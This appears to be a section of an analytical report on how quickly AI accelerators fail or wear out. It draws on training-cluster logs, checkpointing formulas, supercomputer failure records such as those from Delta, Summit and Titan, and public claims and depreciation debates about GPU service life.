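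At Solar Open, the most common identified cause was NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. It was involved in five of 17 recorded events (29%), compared with 1.7% at ByteDance. Part of the difference comes from monitoring, because the Solar Open analysis relied on error codes from the GPU driver, which does not report faults in network cards or optical cables.

DeepSeek has published a year of driver error messages from Fire-Flyer 2, its cluster of 10,000 A100s. The cluster logged 12,970 messages, or about 1.3 per GPU. Errors associated with software, such as a program reading memory it should not, made up 55%. NVLink errors, which DeepSeek attributed to the connectors that join pairs of cards, made up another 43%. The remaining 335 messages were for GPU memory errors and other serious GPU faults, a rate of 3.4 a year per 100 GPUs.

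Even if every one of those 335 had permanently disabled a chip, the annual loss would have been well under 9%. DeepSeek says that a reset fixes most of the memory errors and that a reset or reboot clears the faults it lists as uncorrectable, of which there were 57. The failure for which it usually returns the GPU to the manufacturer, a fault in the control processor, occurred once. However, the cluster uses a version of the A100 that draws much less power than an H100, and the data would not include a chip that died without an error message. DeepSeek also tests every server weekly and takes faulty ones out of service, so it may catch some bad chips before they cause an error in a job.

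### Checkpoints and lost time

The time lost to an interruption depends on how much work the cluster has to repeat from the last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces that work but takes more time.

Let c be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures and t the time between checkpoints. The cluster spends c/t of its time saving. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys t/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The total loss, relative to useful training time, is

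L = c/t + t/(2M)

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. The loss is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best interval:

t = √(2cM)

The formula goes back to a 1974 publication by Young. Suppose a cluster fails every 30 minutes and needs one minute to save a checkpoint. The formula gives a checkpoint interval of t = √(2 × 1 × 30) ≈ 7.7 minutes. Saving adds 1/7.7, or about 13%, to useful training time, and repeated work adds 7.7/60, another 13%. The total is roughly 26%, or about 15 minutes lost for every hour of useful training.

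The time needed to save is the easiest factor for engineers to change. If the same cluster saved in five seconds, the best interval would drop to 2.2 minutes and the loss to about 7.5%. DeepSeek's fast storage lets it save in a few seconds, typically every five minutes. Acme's developers shortened the interval between saves for a 123-billion-parameter model after an earlier run had lost a lot of progress, and added a way to stop a job cleanly and keep its current results. The new run lost much less at each restart.

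Small clusters lose little by saving checkpoints less often than is ideal. Solar Open had an abnormal ending every 56 hours of training and needed about 18 seconds to save. Its operators saved every 2.2 hours for most of the run, about three times the ideal interval, and saving and lost work together took an estimated 2.2% of training time. The average abnormal ending destroyed 0.98 hours of work.

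### Epoch AI's case for a million GPUs

Epoch AI used the same formula to ask whether failures would eventually make training impossible on larger clusters. It assumed one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which, according to a note in the analysis, comes from dividing the GPU-hours in Meta's run (16,384 GPUs for 54 days) by its 419 unplanned interruptions. These include 56 caused by software and 35 caused by network switches and cables. Counting only interruptions caused by GPUs would give one per 79,000 GPU-hours. The broader rate suits Epoch AI's purpose because a training run stops whatever the cause.

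For the Llama run, Epoch AI estimates that saving the model's state to storage takes 2.5 seconds, that the best interval between saves is about four minutes, and that 2.1% of training time is lost as a result. This estimate excludes the time to load the state again after a failure, which Epoch AI puts at about five minutes. With a failure every three hours, loading would add almost 3%. The total loss of about 5% is consistent with Meta's report of more than 90% useful time.

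At a million GPUs, a failure would occur every three minutes. By the same formula, a run that takes 2.5 seconds to save each checkpoint to storage would then lose about 16% of training time. Epoch AI proposes keeping the checkpoint in the memory of other GPUs instead. Each GPU sends a copy of its part of the state, about 4 gigabytes, to four others over the network. This takes roughly a third of a second and reduces the loss at a million GPUs to about 6%. When a server fails, a spare that is already running reads the missing part from a surviving copy. Google has described a similar method for training its Gemini models.

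The copies protect against independent failures, since the servers holding the same data are very unlikely to all fail within seconds of each other. A power cut or fire could destroy all the copies together, and Epoch AI accepts that a run still needs occasional checkpoints in remote storage. It calculates that failures would come as fast as the cluster could save to storage at about 70 million GPUs, or at about 560 million with copies in GPU memory.

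These limits assume a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but a developer with a million GPUs would train a larger one. Epoch AI extends the calculation to larger models and gets limits of 94 billion GPUs or more. However, its formula for model size mistakenly uses the operations a cluster performs in one second instead of those it performs over the whole run. For Meta's 16,384 GPUs, the formula gives a model of about 260 million parameters, while the real one had 405 billion.

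Correcting the formula weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. In a 60-day run, a million GPUs at Epoch AI's assumed speed could train a model of about 4.6 trillion parameters, with a state of 55 terabytes. If network capacity grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, the cluster could send out four copies of that state in a few thousandths of a second. If capacity grew only with the square root of that number, which is Epoch AI's pessimistic case, sending them would take about 4.4 seconds and the loss would be around 22%. That loss is large, but training would still be possible.

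Restart time is the more serious problem. The fraction of time lost to restarts is the restart time divided by the time between failures, and changing the checkpoint interval doesn't reduce it. With a failure every three minutes, 30-second restarts would take up 17% of the time, and five-minute restarts would make progress impossible. Meta's run on 100,000 GPUs already had this problem, which is why Salpekar and colleagues let healthy groups of GPUs continue during a restart. Epoch AI's conclusion that failures won't limit the scale of training probably holds, but it depends on fast restarts at least as much as on fast checkpoints.

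### After a chip leaves the run

Training logs are good evidence of effective capacity, the useful work that a cluster delivers during a run. If supply stopped, better recovery from faults could offset a good deal of attrition. Salpekar and colleagues raised the share of a 100,000-GPU run spent on useful work from 44% to 80%, which increases its output by about 80%. At a permanent loss rate of 9% a year, attrition would take about six years to cancel that gain. A developer could make the gain only once, though, and smaller runs would gain much less.

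Speeding up slow servers can also recover some capacity. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had at least one slow participant and took about 35% longer on average. *TrainMover* traces such delays to background programs and network trouble. Another study cited in *From Detection to Recovery* estimated that they wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours, mainly because work was divided unevenly, which better software can fix without new hardware.

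Training logs do not show how many chips are permanently lost, because they track the job rather than individual servers. When a server fails, the operators replace it and the log continues. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this routine in a run on 480 GPUs. Hardware problems came almost every week, and each time the team removed the faulty server, took one from a reserve of four and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Such a record does not show whether the removed server was back in the reserve the next day or never worked again. As long as the reserve lasted, a run could report excellent uptime while its cluster was losing chips quickly.

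Solar Open kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, and the operators often filled the reserve with servers they did not trust. Over 73 days, three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main job. Excluding the most troublesome servers makes the failure rate measured on the rest lower than the rate for the whole cluster. After a cut-off, operators could not refill the reserve with new machines, and a job that needed exactly 60 servers would eventually have to shrink.

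The logs also cover too little time to show wear, with 54 days in Meta's snapshot and 55 in the Solar Open data. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models trained on a brand-new cluster, notes that new equipment is more likely to include faulty GPUs, as the bathtub curve would suggest. Shilov expects GPUs to fail more often after a year in service, but 54 days of data cannot support that forecast.

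DeepSeek's figures cover slightly more of a chip's life. From October 2023 to March 2024, the number of errors in which a GPU replaced a bad memory row stayed between 16 and 22 a month across the cluster, with no upward trend. However, a chip could run for years before it starts to wear out.

An operator must track each faulty chip after it leaves the run and record whether it returns to use to know how many chips are permanently lost. Few AI companies publish these records. Supercomputer centers have come closer by publishing replacement counts, such as those for the Delta system in Illinois.

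## Errors and replacements recorded in supercomputers

Among supercomputers, Delta at the University of Illinois has the most useful public record for today's chips, because it has both A100s and H100s.

### Six replacements at Delta

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days, or about 1,100 GPU-years, and 608 H100s for 146 days, or 243 GPU-years. Staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory errors that the chips could not repair themselves. The replacement rates were therefore 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. At 9% a year, the rate Shilov gave for H100s, staff would have replaced about 99 A100s and 22 H100s.

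Rates based on so few events are very uncertain. If GPUs fail independently and μ is the expected number of failures, the chance of seeing two or fewer is

P(2 or fewer) = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2)

The chance of seeing two or fewer replacements falls to 2.5% at μ ≈ 7.2. Over 243 GPU-years, that is 3.0% a year, about the highest failure rate that fits two replacements. The chance of seeing two or more falls to 2.5% at μ ≈ 0.24, which gives a lower limit of about 0.1% a year. The true H100 rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. The same method gives 0.1–0.9% for the A100s. These ranges overlap, so the replacements alone do not show that H100s fail more often.

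The six replacements also exclude the period before Delta opened to users, when staff tested the machine and replaced faulty hardware. During that period, serious errors occurred every 0.15 hours across the machine, about ten times as often as later. After the opening, the hazard rate rose and fell without a clear trend. The later rate is more relevant to a cut-off because few chips would be new.

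However, Delta's GPUs were only moderately busy, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept their average temperatures at 40 and 37 °C. The air-cooled H100s in *Cooling Matters* reached 72 °C. With the activation energy of 0.7 eV used earlier, heat-driven wear is about 11 times faster at 72 °C than at 40 °C. If such wear had caused all four A100 replacements, which is unlikely, the same chips at 72 °C would have needed replacing at about 4% a year. Delta is therefore good evidence that cool, moderately busy chips seldom need replacing in their first few years, but weaker evidence about chips in the hottest and busiest AI clusters. Its H100s are also a version that Nvidia builds into one module with a CPU, and their connections may fail at different rates from those of ordinary H100 cards.

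### How a GPU replaces a faulty memory row

Memory errors were the reason for both H100 replacements. GPU memory stores extra check bits with the data, which allow the chip to correct one flipped bit in a word and to detect two without being able to correct them. An uncorrectable error is either a double-bit error or repeated single-bit errors at the same address. On an A100 or H100, recovery goes as follows:

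1. The GPU detects the error and tries to contain it by ending the program that was using the bad data, so that other programs can continue.
2. The driver blocks the page of memory around the fault, so that no other program receives it.
3. The GPU marks the faulty row of memory for replacement by one of its spare rows. This is called row remapping.
4. At the next reset, the hardware sends all requests for the faulty row to the spare one, and the GPU has its full memory again.
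5. If no suitable spare row is left, the remapping fails. The GPU may keep working with the page blocked, but Delta's staff replace GPUs that report such failures repeatedly.

The A100s had 34 uncorrectable errors and remapped the row every time. The H100s had 24, of which 16 led to remapping and eight to a remapping failure. Cui and colleagues calculate that the recovery steps limited the damage from 92% of the H100 errors. Every job that ran into one of these errors still failed. A server was out of service for 19 hours after one H100 error and for two minutes after another.

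The H100s had an uncorrectable error once every 89,000 GPU-hours, 3.2 times as often as the A100s, which had one every 283,000. Most of the gap comes from the amount of memory, because Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes and its A100s have 40. Per gigabyte, the H100s had about a third more errors. The paper suggests this may be because the newer memory uses a lower signaling voltage and has more stacks, which makes heat harder to remove.

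The eight remapping failures probably came from a few H100s with concentrated damage, perhaps the two that staff replaced. In an earlier paper on Delta, Cui and colleagues explain that remapping fails when a single memory bank runs out of spares. They also see the eight failures as a sign that the H100 has too few spare rows, since Nvidia kept the limit of 512 remappings while more than doubling the memory. That is doubtful, because 24 errors across 608 GPUs could hardly have used up 512 rows on any one of them. Without the eight failures, the H100s would have had about 2.1 times as many errors as the A100s, slightly less than their extra memory would predict.

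### Node availability and spare machines

Node availability is the share of time that a server is ready for work. If M is the mean time between failures and R is the mean time to bring a server back, then

availability = M / (M + R)

An A100 server at Delta had a serious error every 154 hours and took 0.88 hours to return to service, so it was available 99.4% of the time. An H100 server had one every 292 hours and took 2.2 hours to return, so it was available 99.3% of the time. At these rates, each server would be unavailable for an average of nine or ten minutes a day.

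These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that every serious error puts a server out of service. Memory-management errors made up 60% of the serious errors on the A100s and 95% on the H100s, and they often come from a program trying to read memory it should not. The paper also reports that GPU downtime took up a total of 5,700 of the roughly 2.8 million server-hours in the study, so the servers were probably available about 99.8% of the time.

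Even these small losses matter to a job that needs every GPU at once. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on all 608 H100s. When recovery took 2.2 hours, the job needed 31 extra GPUs, or 5%, to keep running 99.9% of the time. They estimated that renting a 5% reserve for a cluster of 1,000 servers would cost more than $1 million a month. When recovery took five minutes, the job needed a reserve of only 2%.

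After a supply cut-off, keeping 5% of the stock in reserve would take as much capacity out of use as six years of permanent losses at the H100 rate of 0.82% a year, although the spare GPUs could still run small jobs. Cutting the reserve to 2% would recover more capacity than three years of those losses would remove. The simulation uses the same pessimistic error rates, so the reserve needed in practice may be smaller.

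### Memory errors on larger machines

One machine's error rate can be a very poor guide to another's. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares Delta with two larger American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. It covers 67.8 million GPU-hours on 10,693 GPUs from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Polaris's rate of double-bit errors was 2,556 times Delta's and 8.4 times Perlmutter's.

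Such ratios are a poor guide to how many chips were bad, because the errors came in bursts. Polaris logged 39,144 double-bit errors on October 26, 2023, and none on 66% of days. Delta had two events with such errors in 388 days, on two different GPUs. On each of the three machines, fewer than 0.53% of GPUs had any double-bit error during the study. Even if operators had scrapped all of these GPUs, they would have lost less than 0.75% a year. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many GPUs the operators replaced.

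Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had a similar pattern with an older chip, Nvidia's V100. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, studied its 27,756 GPUs from January 2020 to May 2022, or about 66,000 GPU-years. They matched error logs with serial numbers recorded at each reboot, because staff sometimes moved GPUs between servers. The machine had 295 double-bit errors on 112 GPUs, which is about 0.17% of GPUs affected per year.

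A few GPUs had many of the double-bit errors. One accounted for more than a tenth of them, and 33 had more than one error each. Half of the repeat errors came within 20 hours of the previous error on the same GPU. Oles and colleagues suspect that small manufacturing differences leave some chips more vulnerable. Staff eventually removed 11 of the 33 from service. Summit permanently lost at least 11 GPUs, since staff may have removed others for other faults.

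V100s cannot remap rows, so their driver retires faulty pages of memory instead, up to a limit of 64. Summit logged 35,791 failures to retire a page, but 73% of them came from one job that apparently kept reading the same bad page. Counting those messages as hardware failures would greatly overstate how often the hardware failed. The monthly number of double-bit errors did not rise during the study, so the memory showed no sign of wearing out. However, the data end when Summit's GPUs were only about three or four years old, and the machine was still running when the study was published.

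Temperature had little effect on memory errors in either study. Summit's errors were linked to high power use and sharp changes in power, but not to heat, although some GPUs reached 80–90 °C. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link with temperature, power or utilization. Cooling alone would therefore not prevent most memory errors. These findings are still consistent with the physics of heat-driven wear, because a memory error usually does not mean that a part has worn out.

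### Titan's defective resistors

Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had 18,688 of Nvidia's K20X GPUs, one in each server. It ran from late 2012 to August 2019, and its records are the best public data on a large GPU fleet over its whole life. They also show that a fleet's early years can be a very poor guide to its later ones.

Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan at first had one GPU failure every seven days, compared with a projected one a day. The actual rate was about 0.3% of the GPUs per year, close to the replacement rate of Delta's A100s. Failures began to increase in July 2015. At the peak, when Titan had been in service for about three and a half years, it was losing 12 servers a day, equivalent to 23% a year.

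In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues trace the failures to a type of resistor on the circuit boards that lacked protection against sulfur, not to the GPU chip. Silver sulfide formed in these resistors and eventually broke the electrical connection. The damage was permanent and also occurred in idle GPUs that were powered on, so giving the GPUs less work would not have prevented it.

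Staff could not easily repair the boards, so they had to replace whole GPU modules. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so Oak Ridge faced a small supply cut-off. Nvidia used each card's age, location and heat exposure to predict which would fail, and its model identified over 90% of failing cards at the peak. Oak Ridge replaced the riskiest cards first. It eventually obtained enough modules, some of them newly made, to replace 9,500 GPUs, about half of those in the machine, by July 2017.

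The old and new cards were mixed throughout the machine, which affected large jobs most. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 old GPUs would fail every 11 hours, one on 4,000 new GPUs every 57 hours, and one on equal numbers of each every 18.5 hours. The lab therefore changed its scheduling software to give large jobs more of the new cards. In simulation, this raised the hours large jobs spent on reliable GPUs by a third. After a cut-off, owners could likewise keep their most reliable chips for training runs and use the rest for small jobs.

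### Reading Titan's survival curves

The Titan records cover more than 100,000 GPU-years. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, used them for a survival analysis and published the data. Many GPUs left the machine without failing, either because staff replaced them as a precaution or because Titan shut down. Statisticians call such observations censored, since the eventual failure date is unknown. The Kaplan-Meier method uses them for as long as they last:

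S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all failure times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of units that fail at a given time and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it. Suppose 10 of 100 GPUs fail in the first year, staff then remove 40 healthy ones, and five of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. Estimated two-year survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Dividing the 15 failures by the original 100 GPUs would imply 85% survival, which is too high because nobody observed the 40 removed GPUs in the second year.

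Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had a double-bit error as their first failure and 1,127 lost their connection to the server. Both are typical signs of the failing resistors. Lost connections were most common at around 3.5 years. Double-bit errors peaked near that age and at one other, which suggests two causes. Only a few of the GPUs installed from 2016 on failed, but most of these newer GPUs also had less time to fail.

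These curves may overstate how long the old cards would survive. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that the removed cards would have failed at the same rate as the ones that stayed, but Oak Ridge deliberately removed those most likely to fail. There were only 4,220 first failures but 9,500 replacements, so staff must have removed thousands of cards that had not yet had either kind of failure.

Heat affected how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, so the GPUs at the top ran hottest, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds that they survived less well than those at the bottom. Diamond and Gilbert (2026), in *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure*, modeled when staff chose to replace GPUs, excluding replacements for manufacturing defects. In their model, the advantage of keeping a GPU over replacing it shrank with age about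 three times as fast in the hottest positions as in the coolest. They warn that Titan's hardware differs substantially from that of today's large AI data centers.

### Defects shared by a whole batch

Ostrouchov and colleagues count three rounds of repair work on Titan, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. An early round probably fixed the brittle solder described in HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. The solder was in parts from Cray, which built the machine, and the GPU chips were not at fault there either.

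An average failure rate does not capture the risk of a defect shared by many chips. If a million chips fail independently at 2% a year, about 20,000 will fail in a year, and the total will seldom differ from that by more than 300. But suppose one model makes up 30% of the stock and has a one-in-ten chance of a defect that disables half of its units within two years. The expected loss from the defect is 1.5% of the stock, but the actual loss would be either nothing or 15%.

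A good early record does not rule out such a defect. Titan's GPUs ran well for two and a half years before the resistors started to fail, much longer than the 146 days for which Cui and colleagues observed Delta's H100s or the 54 days covered by Meta's Llama data. Intel's desktop processors, described earlier, had a different kind of shared fault, and Intel could slow the damage with an update, which would not have worked for Titan's resistors.

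A fault in one board design would not affect Google's TPUs or other Nvidia models, so the variety of installed chips limits the damage. A fault in a common component could affect more of them, as only three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Manufacturers normally replace defective units, as happened at Oak Ridge, but after a cut-off owners would have to repair them or run without them.

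### Wrong answers without warning

Error logs miss silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The check bits described above protect the A100's memory, caches and registers, but not the circuits that do the arithmetic, so a worn or defective multiplier can return a wrong number undetected. Even in memory, the check bits are only guaranteed to detect up to two flipped bits in a word, so larger errors may be missed.

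In training, a wrong number from one chip enters the parameter updates that all the chips combine, so it can spoil the whole cluster's work. Zhu and colleagues note that, in the worst case, hardware errors can prevent a model from training properly. Meta attributed six of the 419 unplanned interruptions in its Llama data to silent data corruption, or about 0.25 a year per 100 GPUs, counting only the cases that engineers recognized.

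Finding such a chip requires checking its answers. Running the same calculation on two chips and comparing the results doubles the computation. Matrix multiplication can be checked with much less. If C = A × B, then adding up the rows of A and multiplying the result by B must give the same numbers as adding up the rows of C. For matrices with n rows and columns, this test takes a few times n² operations, while the multiplication takes about 2n³. With n = 1,000, the test adds well under 1% to the work. Rounding makes the two results differ slightly even when the multiplication is correct, so the test has to allow a margin and can miss small errors.

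Silent corruption could become more common as chips age and their transistors slow down, although lowering the clock speed can often prevent it. A chip that still gives wrong answers at a lower speed might be useful for work that is easy to check, but it could not be used for large training runs. The loss rates from Delta and Summit do not include chips that gave wrong answers without anyone noticing.

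### Why the counts differ so much

The table converts the records to a common unit. The figures for Titan's replacements and its peak losses include the resistor defect.

| Machine | What is counted | Number a year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Serious errors | 1,350 |
| Delta, H100 | Serious errors | 750 |
| Delta, A100 | Uncorrectable memory errors | 3.1 |
| Delta, H100 | Uncorrectable memory errors | 9.9 |
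| Delta, A100 | GPUs replaced | 0.36 |
| Delta, H100 | GPUs replaced | 0.82 |
| Summit, V100 | GPUs with a double-bit error | 0.17 |
| Titan, K20X, first years | GPU failures | 0.3 |
| Titan, K20X, peak of the defect | Servers lost | 23 |
| Titan, K20X, to July 2017 | GPUs replaced, average | 11 |

The same A100s at Delta had about 3,700 serious errors for every replacement. A restart removes the cause of most of these errors. For example, the A100s logged 3,857 control processor errors and the H100s only three, a difference the paper attributes partly to better driver software. One faulty GPU could add many errors to the count, even after the researchers merged identical messages that came within seconds of each other. In an earlier test period at Delta, one uncontained memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

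Uncorrectable memory errors are closer to physical damage, but the A100s had 34 of them and none led to a replacement. Replacement counts also depend on each machine's policy. Titan's staff initially waited for several double-bit errors before removing a GPU, but later removed thousands that had not failed. As a result, Titan had more replacements than failures, the reverse of the usual relationship.

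The IBM rate cited earlier, hardware failures of 2–5% a month, is much higher than the replacement rates at Delta. It is equivalent to 24–60 failures a year per 100 units. Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor, so they were more serious than errors that a reboot clears, but they were not permanent losses. If the rate refers to servers with eight GPUs, and one GPU caused each failure, it corresponds to 3–7.5 GPU failures a year per 100 GPUs. The GPU rate would be lower still if some of the failures were in drives, fans, network cards or power supplies. The IBM figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much repair work a cluster needs, but a poor guide to how quickly it permanently loses chips.

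Replacement counts are the best available measure of permanent loss. Delta's counts support an annual loss rate below 1% for A100s and between 0.1% and 3% for H100s, at least for young chips under moderate load. Replacements don't match losses exactly, because a manufacturer may be able to repair a returned card, and staff may keep a damaged GPU in service if it still handles small jobs.

### Old age at full load

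These records contain almost nothing about old chips that have run under heavy load all their lives. Delta's A100s were only about three years old when the study ended and had been busy about half the time. Titan's GPUs reached nearly seven years, but a K20X used at most 235 watts, a third of an H100's 700, and had ordinary memory chips instead of stacked memory. The resistor defect also makes it hard to separate normal aging from the effect of one bad part.

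H100s first reached customers in large numbers around the end of 2022, so the oldest are about four years old. The oldest Blackwell GPUs are about two. Google has used TPUs for much longer but has not published a survival curve for them. The hazard rate in the fifth year and beyond is unknown for all three groups, and users would depend on chips of that age during a long cut-off.

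## How long operators keep their chips in service

Few owners of old accelerators publish records of how long their chips last. Public statements by executives, investors and academics put the life of an AI chip anywhere from one year to more than eight, partly because they mean different things by "life". A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to justify its power and space. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its price in the company's accounts. A supply cut-off would change chips' physical lives little, but it could greatly extend their economic lives.

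### The claim of one to three years

The shortest estimate comes from an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, whom Shilov quoted in 2024. The architect said GPUs in cloud data centers run at 60–70% utilization and expected them to last one or two years under that load, or three at most.

Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traced the quotation to a screenshot of an interview that Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, posted on Twitter. Similar screenshots on the same account came from Tegus, which pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. If this screenshot did too, the architect had a reason to sound certain, because confident experts get more of this work. Shilov could not verify the architect's name but found the claim plausible because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more of heat.

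The screenshot shows an opinion that begins with "I think" and includes no failure count. People who repeat the claim often make it more definite, for example by saying that GPUs last one to two years and reach three only under optimal conditions.

Cloud companies are still renting out H100s delivered in 2023, nearly all of which would have failed by now if three years were the limit, as the architect claimed. Delta's replacement rates also suggest much longer lives, at least for chips that run cool. The architect could still be right about some unusually hot cluster, but nobody has published records from one.

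Goedecke collects evidence that chips last longer, though some of it is no stronger. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News wrote that a university GPU cluster had lasted six years with less than 20% of its GPUs failing, which works out to under 3.7% a year. The Summit supercomputer is better evidence. It ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators ever had to buy a second set.

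### Old chips still at work

The best-known claim that AI chips stay in service for many years concerns Google's TPUs. Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google's AI infrastructure, said in a public conversation transcribed in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were 100% utilized. He added that users would prefer the latest generation but "they'll take whatever they can get".

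If Vahdat is right, three years is not an upper limit for TPUs. But he was describing TPUs still in service, and Google has not published how many of the same age have failed. If half of a batch failed every two years, about 6% would remain after eight years. At an annual loss rate of 9%, 47% would remain, and at 2%, 85%. Vahdat's statement fits all three cases, because Google could keep every remaining chip busy. "Utilization" may also mean that users have booked every available chip, which is a lighter load than running each one at full speed. TPUs of that age also draw less power than an H100.

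On February 3, 2026, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in an interview that it had never retired an A100 server. According to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), a machine-written account of the interview, he made an exception for servers that had failed. His statement is therefore good evidence that Amazon had not retired any A100s because they were obsolete, but it too does not show how many had broken. Garman said that A100s were sold out and that some customers needed them for scientific calculations, which require more numerical precision than newer chips offer. The oldest A100s were then less than six years old, and Garman put the life of a server at five to six years.

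CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has gone further and signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. That is nine years after the A100 first went on sale, though Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes it as nine years after deployment. Nvidia made the chip until 2024, so CoreWeave's could be about five to nine years old when the contract ends. A contract is stronger evidence than a remark because CoreWeave has to supply the computing power, if necessary by replacing failed chips with spares.

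Microsoft stopped offering Azure servers with Nvidia's K80 and P100 GPUs in 2023, about nine and seven years after those chips launched, and servers with the V100 in 2025, about eight years after launch. The servers themselves were younger, since Microsoft began renting them out some time after each chip's launch. Because a cloud company withdraws a whole model on a single date, whatever the condition of individual machines, these dates show how long Microsoft found the chips worth offering. Many of the chips probably remained usable for longer.

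The longest estimate comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In an interview after the company's Berlin conference in October 2026, he said that people had assumed chips would last four years but were discovering that they might last eight or more. 赵, in *黄仁勋回应焦点*, reports that Huang credited the longer life to Nvidia's continuing software updates and expected seven to eight years from Vera Rubin, the company's next generation of chips. *黄仁勋定调，GPU能用8年* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the chips can run any AI model and that there are enough buyers for used ones.

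These are all reasons an old chip would stay useful, and none concerns wear. 凤凰网 also reports that Nvidia designs both Blackwell and Vera Rubin for seven to eight years of use. That would be a claim about how long the chips physically last, but even the oldest Blackwell GPUs are far too young to confirm it, and Nvidia has not published the tests behind it.

Huang has an interest in the matter. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk* reports that he called the risk lower than for any other asset while arguing that lenders should accept Nvidia's chips as collateral. 赵's report that Nvidia has guaranteed the resale value of chips in some financing deals is more persuasive, because Nvidia would lose money on those deals if old chips became worthless. However, the guarantees also help its customers borrow money to buy more chips.

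### Depreciation

A company that buys a chip does not count the whole price as an expense in the year of purchase. It spreads the price over the chip's accounting life, a practice called depreciation. The simplest method, straight-line depreciation, charges the same amount every year. For a chip that costs C and has an accounting life of L years, and will have no scrap value, the formulas are

annual charge = C / L

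book value after t years = C × (1 − t / L)

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which has an annual depreciation charge of $10,000 if it is written off over four years and $5,000 if over eight.

| End of year | Book value with a four-year life | Book value with an eight-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
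| 4 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 8 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $12,000 a year after running costs. In each of the first four years, the owner reports a profit of $2,000 if the chip is depreciated evenly over four years and $7,000 if it is depreciated over eight, though the chip and the cash are the same. If the chip breaks at the end of the fourth year, an owner who chose eight years has to write off the remaining $20,000 at once, which cancels the extra $5,000 of profit reported in each of the four years.

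The choice of accounting life matters a great deal to companies that borrow to buy chips. Doubling it halves the yearly depreciation charge and raises the book value of the chips owned by indebted cloud companies such as CoreWeave, according to 凤凰网.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argued in November 2025 that the largest technology companies were depreciating their chips over too many years. The companies assume lives of five or six years, while Nvidia now releases a new design about once a year. Burry estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era".

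Estimates of how much companies understate depreciation depend heavily on the assumed true life of the chips. Suppose companies own chips that cost $352 billion and depreciate them over six years. If the chips really last three years, the annual charge is too low by a sixth of the price (1/3 − 1/6), or $176 billion over three years. If they last five years, the annual shortfall is a thirtieth of the price (1/5 − 1/6), or about $35 billion over the same period.

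Burry's critics mostly replied that old chips still have plenty of work. Ma cites three reasons from the research firm Alpine Macro. Software updates had made the A100 two to three times faster than its initial version. Demand was growing for inference, the running of finished models to answer users' requests, which often does not need the newest chips. And Chinese buyers, who cannot easily get the best chips, wanted older ones. According to Tom's Hardware, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization, though she was rounding up, since the A100 went on sale in 2020.

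The dispute was still unsettled a year later. In November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software could keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, replied that even if old chips still work, that does not prove that the accounting is right or that the chips were a good investment. If a chip runs for eight years but earns most of its money in the first three, equal yearly depreciation charges would overstate early profits.

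Rajgopal also reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider can learn. He chose Meta because it uses its computing power itself and has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet, and in a shorter version of the article he called for a fleet table that investors could audit.

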